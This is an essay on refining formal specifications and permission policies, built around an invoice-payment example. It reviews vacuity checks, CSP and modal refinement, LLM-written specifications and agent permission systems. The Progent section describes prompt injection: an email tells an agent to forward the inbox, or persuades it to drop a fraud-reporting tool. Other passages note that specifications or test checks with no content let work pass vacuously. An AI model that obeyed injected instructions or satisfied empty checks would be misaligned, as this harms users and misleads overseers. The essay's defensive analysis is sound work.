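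The clerk's contract fails this check, because a clerk can't keep answering questions if the system stops asking. The company could instead have assumed that the clerk answers every question within a day. The clerk can satisfy this assumption whatever the system does, so the system can't make it false by asking nothing. With this assumption, V3 would have made the contract unrealizable, and the reviewer would have noticed the conflict between the spending freeze and the promise to pay.

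*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a tool that can help find weak points in contracts already in force. It shows the specification writer the positions from which the system can force its environment to break an assumption. In one example, a robot can trap a second robot so that the second can't behave as the specification assumes.

### Keeping a witness for each requirement

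These tests suggest a procedure that people without training in model checking can follow. Whoever adds a requirement also supplies a *witness trace*, a permitted run in which the requirement applies and the system meets it. For a contract, the run must also satisfy the assumption. If a requirement needs an endless run, a finite beginning followed by a repeating loop can usually describe it.

Before each revision takes effect, a program replays every stored witness against the draft. If the draft forbids a witness, the program searches for another. If there is none, the requirement has become vacuous, and a person has to decide whether that is acceptable. The table shows the result for three requirements the company might have had since V0.

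| Requirement | Witness under V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log every payment | pay 900, log it | replaced: pay 400, log it | replaced: pay 100, log it | lost | lost |
| Record the decision after every question | ask about 400, record the decision | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Give a reason for every refusal | refuse 900, give a reason | kept | kept | kept | kept |

The replacements under V1 and V2 need no human attention, because the company can still pay somebody. The loss under V3 shows the reviewer that the system can't pay anyone, which none of the tests in the previous section detected.

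It helps to record which requirement each witness belongs to. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for specifications written by language models. Its tool, VeriSpecGen, splits a description into single requirements, generates tests for each, and records which requirements each test checks. When a test fails, the model rewrites only the relevant clauses. Some tests are input-output pairs that the specification should accept, and others are wrong outputs that it should reject. A valid tightening can't make a rejected output acceptable, so afterward a reviewer only needs to rerun the tests that the specification should accept.

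A witness shows only that the rulebook permits a situation, which a particular system may never reach. The system that refuses every invoice satisfies V0, but never makes a payment to log. The company should therefore also check that its actual system can produce each witness, or some other run in which the requirement applies. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) applies this idea during construction, with a tool that builds systems with at least one interesting witness for each way of strengthening the specification. The tool can keep adding witnesses until the user decides that the system does what they intended.

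### When somebody wants the vacuity

A ban is supposed to make some requirements vacuous. If a factory stops using a poisonous solvent, its rules for storing the solvent no longer apply, and that is an improvement. A procedure that rejected every revision with a lost witness would therefore prevent a company from banning a dangerous operation outright.

This is a good reason to have a person review a lost witness instead of rejecting the revision automatically. The reviewer should ask whether the banned operation was a hazard or a safeguard. V3 bans payments, so none can go unlogged, and the ban protects the company at least as well as the logging rule did. But V4 removes one of the company's safeguards, asking a human, and the requirement to record human decisions doesn't replace it.

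A reviewer should have a manageable number of decisions to make. Once a requirement becomes vacuous, it stays vacuous under further tightening, so this can happen to each requirement at most once in a chain of tightenings. One ban may make many requirements vacuous at the same time, but the reviewer can group them by cause, using something like Maoz and Shalom's vacuity core, and decide about the ban once.

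Even when the vacuity is intended, the company should usually keep the requirement in the text. Deleting it under V4 changes no permission and therefore counts as a tightening. But if the company later allows the system to ask humans again, the old requirement will apply immediately only if it is still in the text, and otherwise the system will be free to ask without recording the decisions. Maoz and Shalom found that removing vacuous elements can make synthesis much faster, so the company might want to remove them from the copy that a tool uses but keep them in the official version.

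### Specifications written by language models

Language models increasingly write formal specifications, and a specification with no content passes verification easily. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the extreme case of a postcondition that consists only of "true", which every program satisfies. A model could also add this postcondition to a rulebook without breaking the tightening-only rule, because the addition changes no permission. According to the paper, experts still have to distinguish substantial specifications from trivial ones manually.

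Less extreme cases are harder to notice. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for sorting a list that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark pairs 3,234 formal statements with requirements in ordinary English. In 182 of the pairs written in the verification language Dafny, the statement doesn't match the requirement, yet the verifier accepts the program every time. These mismatches were made by deliberately changing correct pairs, and the benchmark's design requires them to pass, so the result is not an error rate for language models. It does show that successful verification is no evidence that a statement matches its requirement.

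In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model translates the formal statement into English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. Its success rates on matching and mismatched Dafny pairs averaged 93.1 per cent. A single model given both texts scored 84.0 per cent, or 88.9 per cent when also given the tool's list of harmless rewordings and typical errors. The tool's advantage over the single model with the list shrank as the judging model got stronger. In a variant where the judging model was also given the formal statement, the difference was within a point for the strongest judge. Translating without seeing the requirement seems useful for human reviewers too, because someone who has just read what a rule is meant to do may assume it does.

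Two other 2026 studies examined specifications written by models. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs along with the requirements. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was syntactically valid and consistent with the requirement. Sometimes the verifier accepted the incorrect program under the generated specification. In two test settings, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 12 and 13 specifications that were too weak, and 17 and 21 that were wrong because of the faulty program. A witness alone wouldn't expose either mistake, because a wrong requirement can apply to many runs.

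*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested specifications by running them on concrete cases. Some of these cases came from the programming contest site Codeforces, where users had written them to try to break each other's solutions. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (25.7 per cent) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. A company therefore shouldn't rely only on the model that drafted a revision to decide whether the revision has content.

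It would be safer for every new requirement to come with a second example, a run that the old version permits and the new requirement forbids. Nobody can supply one for a postcondition of "true", and the author of the sorting rule would soon discover that it still permits the empty list. VeriSpecGen's tests with wrong outputs serve the same purpose. With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6 per cent on a benchmark for writing specifications, and across the models tested it improved on the baselines by up to 31.8 points.

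The same precaution could help with checks that aren't written in logic. AI agents often must pass a command or a set of software tests before their work counts as finished. *Bounded Loops* applies vacuity to these checks and reports that there is no automatic way to tell whether a check constrains anything. Until there is one, a team can keep a deliberately faulty piece of work for each check and confirm after every change that the check still rejects it.

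## Requiring some behaviour to stay possible

The tests in the last two sections check for damage that trace inclusion does not detect. Another approach is to strengthen the definition of refinement so that a revision that removes too much no longer counts as a tightening. Three stronger definitions are in common use. The first also compares what a system may decline to do, the second treats inputs and outputs differently, and the third separates what a specification requires from what it merely allows. All three reject V5, but only the third can protect payment while still letting the system choose its own answers.

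### Comparing what a system may decline

Communicating sequential processes (CSP) is Tony Hoare's notation for systems that interact through shared events. An event happens only if the system and its environment both take part in it. Roscoe's *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency* (1997) describes a process called STOP, which never takes part in any event. As explained earlier, such a process refines every specification by trace inclusion.

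CSP therefore also records *failures*. A failure is a pair (s, X), where s is a finite trace and X is a set of events that the system may decline after s, however long the environment offers them. CSP calls X a refusal set, but declining an event is different from the invoice system's answer "refuse", which is itself an event. V′ *failures-refines* V when

- traces(V′) ⊆ traces(V)
- failures(V′) ⊆ failures(V)

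The new version may do only what the old one could do, and may decline only what the old one could decline.

To apply this to the invoice example, we treat the arrival of an invoice and the answer as separate events. Each version from V0 to V4 accepts any invoice and then lets the system choose among the permitted answers. After an invoice of 900, a system under V1 might choose "refuse", so it may decline "pay" and "ask". V4 permits only "refuse" for that invoice, so it declines the same two events and is a failures refinement of V1. V5 permits no answer to an invoice of 900, so it declines all three. No earlier version can decline all three, so V5 refines none of them.

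A general result also explains why V5 fails. Roscoe calls a process *deterministic* if it never gets stuck in endless internal activity and, after any trace, can't both accept and decline the same event. According to Roscoe, these are exactly the processes with no refinement other than themselves. V4 is deterministic because it always refuses. Once the company adopts V4, no revision that changes anything can pass, so the chain stops at V4, one step before its requirements would become impossible to meet.

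V3 and V4 still pass. V2 let the system choose its answer to an invoice of 100, so the system could already decline to pay, and a version that always declines adds no new failures. CSP can express a stronger requirement, because it distinguishes an *internal choice*, which the system makes, from an *external choice*, which the environment makes. The two have the same traces but different failures. If V0 had required the system to accept payment of an invoice of 100 whenever the environment offers it, V3 would fail. But this requirement does more than keep payment possible. A supplier who agreed only to payment could make the system pay every invoice of 100, and a system built to ask about some of them instead would break the rules.

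Comparing failures alone doesn't rule out a system that consults its fraud list for ever, because the system never declines anything while it is busy internally. The standard definition of refinement in CSP therefore also compares *divergences*, the traces after which a system may continue internally for ever. The tool FDR, short for Failures/Divergences Refinement, can check traces, failures, or failures with divergences. *Translating between models of concurrency* (Mestel and Roscoe, 2019) shows how to convert questions about failures into ones about trace inclusion, using an operator that gives some events priority over others.

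Failures refinement composes, so refining each part also refines the combination. It also prevents the deadlock described earlier, in which one team decided to pay only after logging and the other to log only after paying. A system can deadlock exactly when it can decline every event, so refinement preserves freedom from deadlock. If the original parts could not deadlock together, their refinements can't either. Since the two teams' revisions do deadlock together, at least one of them must fail the refinement check. If the original specifications let each part choose privately to go second, the original combination could already deadlock, and checking that combination would have revealed the deadlock before either team started work.

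### Accepting more and producing less

CSP treats all events alike, but the system controls only its answers, and suppliers control the invoices. *Alternating simulation* uses this distinction. As Benveniste and colleagues define it, a state q′ of the new version refines a state q of the old one when

- q can produce every output that q′ can produce
- q′ accepts every input that q accepts
- the states reached by these matching steps are related in the same way

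The new version therefore accepts every input the old version accepts and produces only outputs the old version could produce. This is the rule for contracts, applied at each step. A program can check it by running the deletion procedure for realizability on pairs of states, one from each version.

De Alfaro and Henzinger based their *interface automata* on this relation. An interface automaton doesn't have to accept every input, and leaving one out encodes the assumption that the environment won't send it. When two interface automata run together, a pair of states is illegal if one can produce an output that the other doesn't accept. Removing these pairs, and then any others that become illegal as a result, gives the combined interface. The two automata are incompatible if the starting pair is removed. Refining the parts keeps them compatible and refines the combination, as independent implementability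 requires.

V1 to V4 accept all three amounts and never add an answer, so they pass. V5 has no answer for an invoice of 900. Every round must have an answer, so V5 can't accept that invoice. It fails because V4 accepted it.

This depends on the rule that every round has an answer. If the record allowed silence, V5 could accept the invoice, produce nothing and still pass, because it would add no outputs. Software testers avoid this by treating silence as observable. Cavalcanti, Hierons and Nogueira describe this silence, called *quiescence*, as a state in which the system can take no internal step and can only wait for input. Quiescence is the only kind of refusal in ioco, a relation that testers use to compare a system with its specification. Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) study ioco together with alternating simulation, and note that the relations they compare coincide for deterministic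 systems. If silence counts as an output, V5 fails again, because V4 never stayed silent.

Alternating simulation is more lenient than failures refinement about new inputs. As with a weakened precondition, it doesn't limit what the new version does with inputs the old one didn't accept, such as invoices of 2,000. A company that uses it should make sure that V0 accepts every input that could arrive and sets limits on the answers.

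### Required and allowed steps

Neither of these definitions protects payment, because payment is an output that the system chooses, and both let such outputs disappear. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) proposed a kind of specification that can protect payment, called a *modal transition system*. It has *required* steps, which every implementation must have, and *allowed* steps, which an implementation may have.

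*20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) uses a measurement system to show why specifications need to distinguish required steps from allowed ones. One specification says that the system receives a request, polls its sensor and reports the value. Another says that it logs every value it polls. If each specification had to match the implementation exactly, no system could satisfy both, because the first contains no logging and the second contains no requests or reports. If each specification instead allows the steps that only the other requires, a single system can satisfy both.

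V′ is a modal refinement of V when

- V′ has a matching required step for every required step of V
- V has a matching allowed step for every allowed step of V′
- matching steps lead to states that are related in the same way

When a rulebook judges each round separately, as the invoice rules do, we can write this as a chain of inclusions:

required(V) ⊆ required(V′) ⊆ allowed(V′) ⊆ allowed(V)

The required steps form a *floor* and the allowed steps a *ceiling*. Modal refinement can raise the floor by requiring more steps and lower the ceiling by allowing fewer, but it can't do the reverse.

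Suppose V0 allows all nine pairs and requires (100, pay). V1 and V2 keep this pair, so they pass. V3 forbids all payment. If it also drops the requirement, it breaks the first condition. If it keeps the requirement, it requires a step that it doesn't allow. In both cases the failed check identifies (100, pay) as the lost behaviour, which is more useful to the author than learning only that the revision is too strict.

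If V3 keeps the requirement, no system can satisfy V3. Benveniste and colleagues describe how a program can find such contradictions. The program marks as inconsistent any state with a required step that the specification doesn't allow, removes the allowed steps that lead to that state, and repeats. Under V3 the state "an invoice of 100 is waiting" is inconsistent, so the program removes the step that leads there. The starting state then can't accept an invoice of 100, which it is required to do, so it is inconsistent too.

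A required step constrains systems as well as later versions. The system that refuses every invoice satisfied V0 to V4 under trace inclusion, but it fails this V0 because it has no step for paying an invoice of 100. A system that can pay such an invoice but always asks instead would still pass. To ensure that payments actually occur, the specification needs a liveness property or a deadline.

The table shows the result of applying each definition to the five revisions. Each column compares the revised version with V0, and the last two columns assume that every round has an answer.

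| Version | Trace inclusion | Failures refinement | Alternating simulation | Modal refinement, with (100, pay) required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| V2 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| V3 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| V4 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| V5 | passes | fails | fails | fails |

Modal refinement includes alternating simulation as a special case. *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories*, by Larsen, Nyman and Wąsowski, shows that interface automata correspond to a subset of modal transition systems, on which the two relations coincide. In that subset, outputs are never required. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) adds required outputs and still treats every allowed input as required, so a component that accepts every input but never produces an output no longer satisfies every interface.

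A program can check modal refinement with the same procedure of deleting pairs of states. If the check succeeds, every implementation of the new version is also an implementation of the old one. The check can fail even when this is true, because two specifications can have exactly the same implementations without one being a modal refinement of the other, as Antonik and colleagues show.

Modal refinement composes, with some limits. When two specifications run together and share a step, the combination requires that step only if both parts do, so a floor for the whole system depends on every part involved. New internal steps, such as consulting a fraud list, can also cause problems. *Strong* modal refinement compares steps one by one, while *weak* modal refinement ignores internal steps. *Interface Theories for (A)synchronously Communicating Modal I/O-Transition Systems* (2011) reports that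 weak refinement can make two compatible parts incompatible in the strict sense, because a part that is busy internally may not be ready for a message at once. Weak refinement does preserve a weaker form of compatibility that allows for such delays.

### The room between floor and ceiling

A company can use a floor without adopting modal transition systems. It fixes a set of behaviours F and accepts a revision only if

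F ⊆ V′ ⊆ V

Both checks are inclusions, so the tools for comparing two versions can run them. With F = {(100, pay)}, a policy is a set of permitted pairs that includes (100, pay). V1 has eight pairs, and a revision may keep or remove each of the other seven, so 2⁷ = 128 policies lie between F and V1. For V2 there are 2⁶ = 64.

Some of these policies are useless in other ways. For example, removing V2's two remaining answers to an invoice of 900 leaves the floor intact but makes the specification unrealizable. The table gives the number of policies that still have an answer for every amount, and shows the effect of adding (400, ask) and (900, ask) to the floor.

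| Ceiling | Policies that contain (100, pay) | Of these, realizable | Policies that contain the larger floor, all realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 256 | 196 | 64 |
| V1 | 128 | 84 | 32 |
| V2 | 64 | 36 | 16 |
| V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger floor works like the fallback action described earlier, except that the fallback can differ between situations. For rules that look back at earlier rounds, the author also has to decide when the floor applies. If payment of an invoice of 100 had to be possible after every finite trace, the floor would rule out the sensible requirement "After two refusals in a row, ask a human". If it only had to be possible in the first round, a revision could ban it from the second round onwards.

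If two teams' revisions both contain the fixed floor F, so does the merged version, which is their intersection. But a requirement that at least one of several behaviours stay possible can fail after a merge even if both revisions meet it. Suppose the company requires that at least one answer to an invoice of 400 stay possible. One team leaves only "ask" and the other leaves only "refuse". Each revision passes, but the merged version allows no answer. A floor should therefore name particular behaviours where possible, and the company still has to test "at least one" requirements after each merge.

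If the floor can also change, merging becomes harder. One team might add (400, ask) to the floor while another bans asking about invoices of 400. Both revisions are valid modal refinements of the original, but they contradict each other.

A company can also make only a limited number of changes if the floor may only rise and the ceiling may only fall. Each revision that changes anything adds at least one pair to the floor or removes at least one from the ceiling, so it at least halves the number of policies left. With V0 as the ceiling and (100, pay) as the floor, eight pairs are open, so the company can make at most eight such revisions before the floor and the ceiling are the same. Antonik and colleagues point out that a specification whose required and allowed steps coincide can't be refined further. The company would then have a working system, but the rule wouldn't allow it to make any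 more changes in response to a new kind of fraud.

### Who sets the floor, and who may lower it

The people who write safety revisions are a poor choice to control the floor, because its purpose is to limit them, and it couldn't do that if they could lower it in the same revision that removes a behaviour. Suppliers, and the department that has to pay them, know better what the system is for. But they may ask for the floor to include too much, and the company can't later ban a behaviour in it, even one that turns out to be dangerous. It therefore seems best to keep the floor small and give control of it to somebody who neither writes the revisions nor benefits directly from the payments.

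The company should agree on the floor before the first tightening, for the same reason it has to choose a fallback action early. If it also has a protected core, meaning a set of prohibitions that even a loosening may not remove, the floor must contain nothing the core forbids.

Modal refinement never permits a company to lower the floor, which seems too strict for a safety rule. Lowering the floor permits no new behaviour, so every safety proof about the current version still holds. People do lose the assurance that they can keep relying on a behaviour. But if fraudsters start sending false invoices for 100, a ban on all payment may be the right response, and a company that could never lower its floor would have to keep paying.

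But a company that lowers the floor whenever it blocks a revision will still end up with V4. To guard against this, the company could require whoever controls the floor to decide separately on each behaviour to be removed from it and to record the reason.

An emergency might not require lowering the floor if the record includes dates. The company could replace V3 with "Pay nothing before 1 May". This tightens V2, and the system may pay invoices of 100 again on 1 May without a loosening, because the rule never forbade later payments. A floor that required payment to become possible again within 30 days would allow a short freeze but not a permanent one.

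### AutoCedar

Floors and ceilings are also useful when a language model writes the policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns requirements in ordinary English into policies in Cedar, the access-control language. A model can write a Cedar policy that looks right but grants access that nobody approved. AutoCedar therefore builds a *target*, made up of floors and ceilings, before it uses a model to write the policy.

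Their example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members may download any track. The producer may also download any track. Nobody may download a track under embargo, fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app denies everything else. AutoCedar processes these sentences in several steps:

1. It splits the document into sentences and gives each one a tag, so that everything it produces later can refer to its source.
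2. A model proposes the vocabulary, such as the fact that each album has a band and each band has members. If the application already has a vocabulary, AutoCedar starts from that.
3. The model draws up an *intent map*, which records what each sentence applies to. Here it lists two ways to be allowed to download, as a band member or as the producer, and one restriction, the embargo, that applies to both.
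4. The model translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition. For the embargo, the condition is that the track is not under embargo.

A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece. AutoCedar then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved pieces, so nobody has to write them. The calculation handles each *scope* separately, where a scope is one type of user, one action and one type of resource. It follows three rules:

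- Each way of being allowed gives one floor, which combines its own conditions with every restriction on the scope. Band members, for instance, must be able to download their band's tracks that are not under embargo.
- If the document lists every way of being allowed, the ceiling is the union of the floors. The policy then has to permit exactly those requests.
- If the list may be incomplete, each restriction becomes a ceiling, and the policy may decide the remaining requests either way.

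AutoCedar asks the reviewer when the document doesn't specify whether a list is complete. In the album example, the sentence that denies everything else shows that the list is complete, so the floors and ceilings coincide.

Let P be the set of requests that a proposed policy permits. Cedar's solver-based analysis checks that

- F ⊆ P for every floor F
- P ∩ q ⊆ C for every ceiling C on a scope q
- P ∩ G ≠ ∅ for every *workflow slice* G, a set of requests of which the policy must permit at least one

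AutoCedar never creates workflow slices, but a target from elsewhere may contain them. The solver also checks that the policy never causes a runtime error. The album example needs seven checks: three for floors, two for ceilings and two for errors.

The solver also tests the target before any policy exists. Each condition must permit some requests but not all, which catches trivial conditions. Each floor must contain at least one request. If a floor is empty, AutoCedar finds a minimal set of contradictory conditions and can send them back for correction.

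When a proposed policy fails, AutoCedar tells the model to tighten it if it breaks a ceiling and to loosen it if it breaks a floor. The model also receives a counterexample if there is one. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver's counterexample was a producer downloading a track under embargo. The model may then try again, by default up to 20 times in all, but it can't change the target.

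To test this last stage, Vatsa and colleagues built a benchmark of 221 tasks, each with a vocabulary and a target. Seventy-nine are variations on official Cedar examples, and they wrote the other 142 by hand. AutoCedar found a policy that met the target in every task with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.67 attempts and cost about four cents per task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.51 attempts and cost about two cents. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 84 when it saw the target but had only one attempt, 94 when it could retry with the raw output of Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback.

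These results show that a model can satisfy a given target. Vatsa and colleagues separately tested whether AutoCedar derives the right target, using 200 cases with a reference policy. They compared AutoCedar with having the model write the policy directly. Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and received the same requirement and vocabulary. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89 per cent), compared with 132 cases (66 per cent) for the policy the model wrote directly.

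Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were unfinished runs. In the other 19, the policy satisfied its targets, but the targets were wrong. In 16 cases a floor included requests that the reference policy denied, in two a ceiling excluded requests that it permitted, and one case had both errors. A faulty floor is also a safety problem, because it forces the policy to grant access that it should deny. The error rate may be higher in practice, because a language model wrote the requirements for these cases from structured descriptions, and Vatsa and colleagues say the result is more explicit than real documents.

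In another test, on three sets of real requirements, AutoCedar had to create the vocabulary itself. Of 316 requests, its vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly.

The reviewer's approval matters most for mistakes that no later check can catch. Suppose the vocabulary records "band member" as a role without specifying the band. Members of any band could then download the album, and the policy would pass every check, because the floors and ceilings would use the same faulty role. The paper does not yet measure how well human reviewers catch such mistakes. The target also covers only the actions mentioned in the document. If the model's policy permitted some other action, such as deleting tracks, no ceiling would prohibit it.

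AutoCedar checks a policy against a fixed target and doesn't compare one version with the next. When a reviewer corrects a requirement, AutoCedar sends back only the affected sentences, recalculates the target and checks a new policy against it. The new policy can be looser than the old one and still pass. A company that also wanted a tightening-only rule could have the solver check that the new policy permits nothing the old one denied.

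That extra check would be useful even for corrections that look like tightenings. In one of the paper's examples, the old policy admitted any user marked as a producer, but a reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album. If the new condition checks only whether the user is this album's producer, it also admits an album's producer who isn't marked as a producer. The old policy denied that person, so the correction would be a loosening. Requiring both conditions would make it a tightening.

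## Handling a revision that has to loosen

If a company adopts V5 by mistake, a tightening-only rule stops it from repairing the mistake, since even restoring V4 is a loosening.

A rule can stop being right when circumstances change. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives the example of a hospital rule that staff must document an intervention within a set time after a low-oxygen alarm. The time limit suits a particular group of patients, number of staff and type of sensor. If any of these changes, staff may start missing the limit regularly. The alarm records alone can't show whether the limit no longer suits the ward or care has become worse.

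New tasks can also require loosening the rules. If the company wants its invoice system to follow up on late deliveries, it has to let the system write to suppliers. People who need to loosen the rules but have no procedure for it may do so less openly, for example by redefining a term or starting a new rulebook.

### Approval for expansions only

One solution is to let permissions shrink automatically but require approval before they grow. Progent, the permission system for AI agents, does this during a single task. A language model writes a policy for the task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The policy allows a tool call if at least one permission covers it and no prohibition does.

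Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P permits. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If an update permits no new calls, it is a *narrowing*, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an *expansion* and needs approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

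In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes an expansion that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy by restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion and the approver can reject it.

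The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one, because both start with text that a tool returned to the agent and both add permissions. The solver's role is to prevent either from taking effect without a decision.

The Progent paper first defines an expansion as an update that makes the permitted set strictly larger, and calls every other update a narrowing. Later it defines an expansion as any update whose permitted set is not contained in the old one. The definitions differ when the old and new sets are incomparable, meaning neither contains the other. Suppose an update removes permission to message Alice and adds permission to email a stranger. Under the first definition this is a narrowing, so Progent would apply it automatically. Its algorithm uses the later definition, which is right for a tightening-only rule because it counts such an update as an expansion.

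Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. The same model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, ran the agent and wrote the policies. The table shows how often attacks succeeded without Progent and under four settings for approving updates.

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
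| No defence | | | 39.9% |
| Disable Update | not used | not used | 2.5% |
| Auto-Approve | applied | applied | 1.0% |
| Auto-Deny | applied | rejected | slightly under 1.0% |
| Manual Approval | applied | reviewed by a person | 0% |

The paper's main result, a fall in the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, comes from Auto-Approve, which accepts every expansion. This shows that the model wrote good policies, but it does not measure the value of requiring approval. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, before any updates. On this benchmark, requiring approval could prevent at most the remaining 1 per cent of attacks.

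The figure for Manual Approval assumes a careful reviewer who also checks the first policy, never gives unrestricted access to sensitive tools such as money transfers, and rejects any malicious recipient. This reviewer would have few updates to check, since only 6 per cent were expansions.

The paper reports that the first policy alone preserved the agent's *utility* (its success rate on the user's tasks). Auto-Approve improved both utility and security compared with Disable Update. This makes sense because an agent whose policy can't grow may be unable to finish a task it learns about along the way.

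The results also depend on the model. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Both models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The main reason to require approval is the guarantee, which holds even if an attacker completely controls what the model proposes.

### Whether narrowing is safe

Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. This is true of safety properties in the formal sense, since removing permitted calls can't break a prohibition that already held. But V3 and V4 are also narrowings. If the company applied every narrowing automatically, its system could stop paying suppliers, and then stop asking humans, without anyone approving either change.

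Losing the ability to ask is the more worrying change, because asking is a safeguard. When Progent blocks a call, by default it instructs the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the task. An agent that can no longer ask a human might therefore take another permitted action that it would previously have checked with one first.

Attackers might exploit automatic narrowing too. An attacker could send an email meant to convince the model that the agent no longer needs its tool for reporting fraud. If the model then proposed removing the tool, the solver would accept the change, and restoring the tool would need approval. AgentDojo's attack figures wouldn't show this problem unless the attacker's task depended on the tool's removal, although the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks might fall.

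A company can keep most of the convenience by adding a second check. It can apply a narrowing automatically if the new policy still contains the floor and the fallback action, and send any other narrowing to a reviewer.

### Fixing a core and letting the rest change

Lanotte instead keeps part of the specification fixed and lets the rest become looser or stricter. Each specification requires a *response* to follow a *trigger* within a time window, with at least a given probability. For example, a documented intervention might have to follow a low-oxygen alarm within three minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases.

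The designer divides the trigger and the response into a protected part and an adaptive part:

- trigger = protected trigger ∨ adaptive trigger
- response = protected response ∧ adaptive response

The designer also fixes an *envelope*, the set of probabilities and time windows that any version may use. An AI system can then propose revisions. A revision is *admissible*, even if it isn't a tightening, as long as it leaves the protected parts unchanged, changes at most one adaptive part, and keeps the probability and the time window within the envelope.

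Lanotte proves that the following statements hold after any number of admissible revisions:

- The protected trigger still counts as a trigger.
- Every successful response includes the protected response.
- The probability and the time window are within the envelope.

The proof is by induction. Every revision copies the protected parts, and the adaptive parts can only add triggers or make the response more demanding.

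In the hospital example, the protected trigger could be any alarm that a clinical protocol classes as critical, and the protected response could be the documented intervention. A revision may then extend the time window if the envelope allows it, but may not remove the requirement to document an intervention.

The company could do something similar by choosing V1 as a permanent ceiling. Every later version has to refine V1, but it may be looser than the version before it, so anything proved for V1 still holds after every revision. The company could go from V4 back to V2 and still never pay more than 4,000 over ten rounds. But it would lose any guarantee that depends on the stricter rules in V3 or V4, such as the guarantee that the system never pays anyone.

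Progent also lets an organisation write *generic policies*, which stay fixed while the policy for each task changes. Its algorithm ensures that no task's policy can permit a call that the generic policy explicitly forbids. If the generic policy doesn't mention a call, the algorithm leaves the decision to the task's policy, which may permit it. The combined policy can therefore permit calls that the generic policy doesn't, contrary to the paper's claim, so an organisation that uses generic policies as a protected core has to explicitly forbid every call it wants to rule out.

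The core also has to be protected from changes in wording. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security company, describes a scheme in which a Root Policy and an Operational Policy can each require evidence before an AI agent may act. The Operational Policy can add requirements, but it can't remove, weaken, rename or reinterpret those of the Root Policy. The ban on reinterpreting them matters because a new definition can loosen a rule without changing its text.

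A core can easily contain too much. Lanotte warns that no later revision may relax any condition in the protected response, so an over-specified core makes revision impossible. He recommends protecting only conditions whose violation is itself unsafe. If the company had put V4's ban on asking in its core, it could never have allowed the system to consult a human again. A core can also contain too little. If the protected trigger is empty, for example, there is no situation in which the specification must always apply.

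### Good averages can hide failures in the core

A protected requirement can still go unmet, so Lanotte adds a statistical test that a revision must pass before it takes effect. The current version stays in force while a program records how well the proposed one fits new events. The revision passes only if a lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the required level.

An overall success rate can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Let w be the share of triggers that are protected, and let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates for protected and other triggers. The overall rate is

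p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

If 1 per cent of alarms are critical and staff respond to every ordinary alarm but no critical ones, the overall success rate is still 99 per cent. Lanotte calls this *masked core failure*. The remedy is to test the protected triggers separately and require both success rates to be high enough.

He simulated this extreme case with a required success rate of 90 per cent. The table shows how many of 200 runs accepted the faulty revision.

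| Share of triggers that are protected | Overall success rate | Accepted using the overall rate only | Accepted using both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 200 | 0 |
| 3% | 97% | 200 | 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 200 | 0 |
| 7% | 93% | 167 | 0 |

The AI system that proposed the revisions was trained to predict overall success and was never given the success rate for protected triggers, so it wasn't trying to cheat. In 27 of 100 runs of a longer simulation with repeated revisions, the test of the overall rate accepted at least one revision when the success rate for protected triggers was too low. Testing both rates prevented this in all 100 runs.

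In a less extreme example, a simulation of 30,000 hospital alarms, the proposed rule had a success rate of 95.3 per cent overall but only 60.8 per cent for critical alarms. The overall test accepted the rule after 3,321 alarms, while the combined test never accepted it.

The extra test can take a long time. With the settings in one of the paper's examples, the program needs 928 successful responses to protected triggers, with no failures, to confirm a success rate of 90 per cent. If only 1 per cent of triggers are protected, it must observe about 92,800 triggers on average. The test can also delay good revisions. In one experiment, it accepted none of 100 revisions whose true success rate for protected triggers was 92 per cent.

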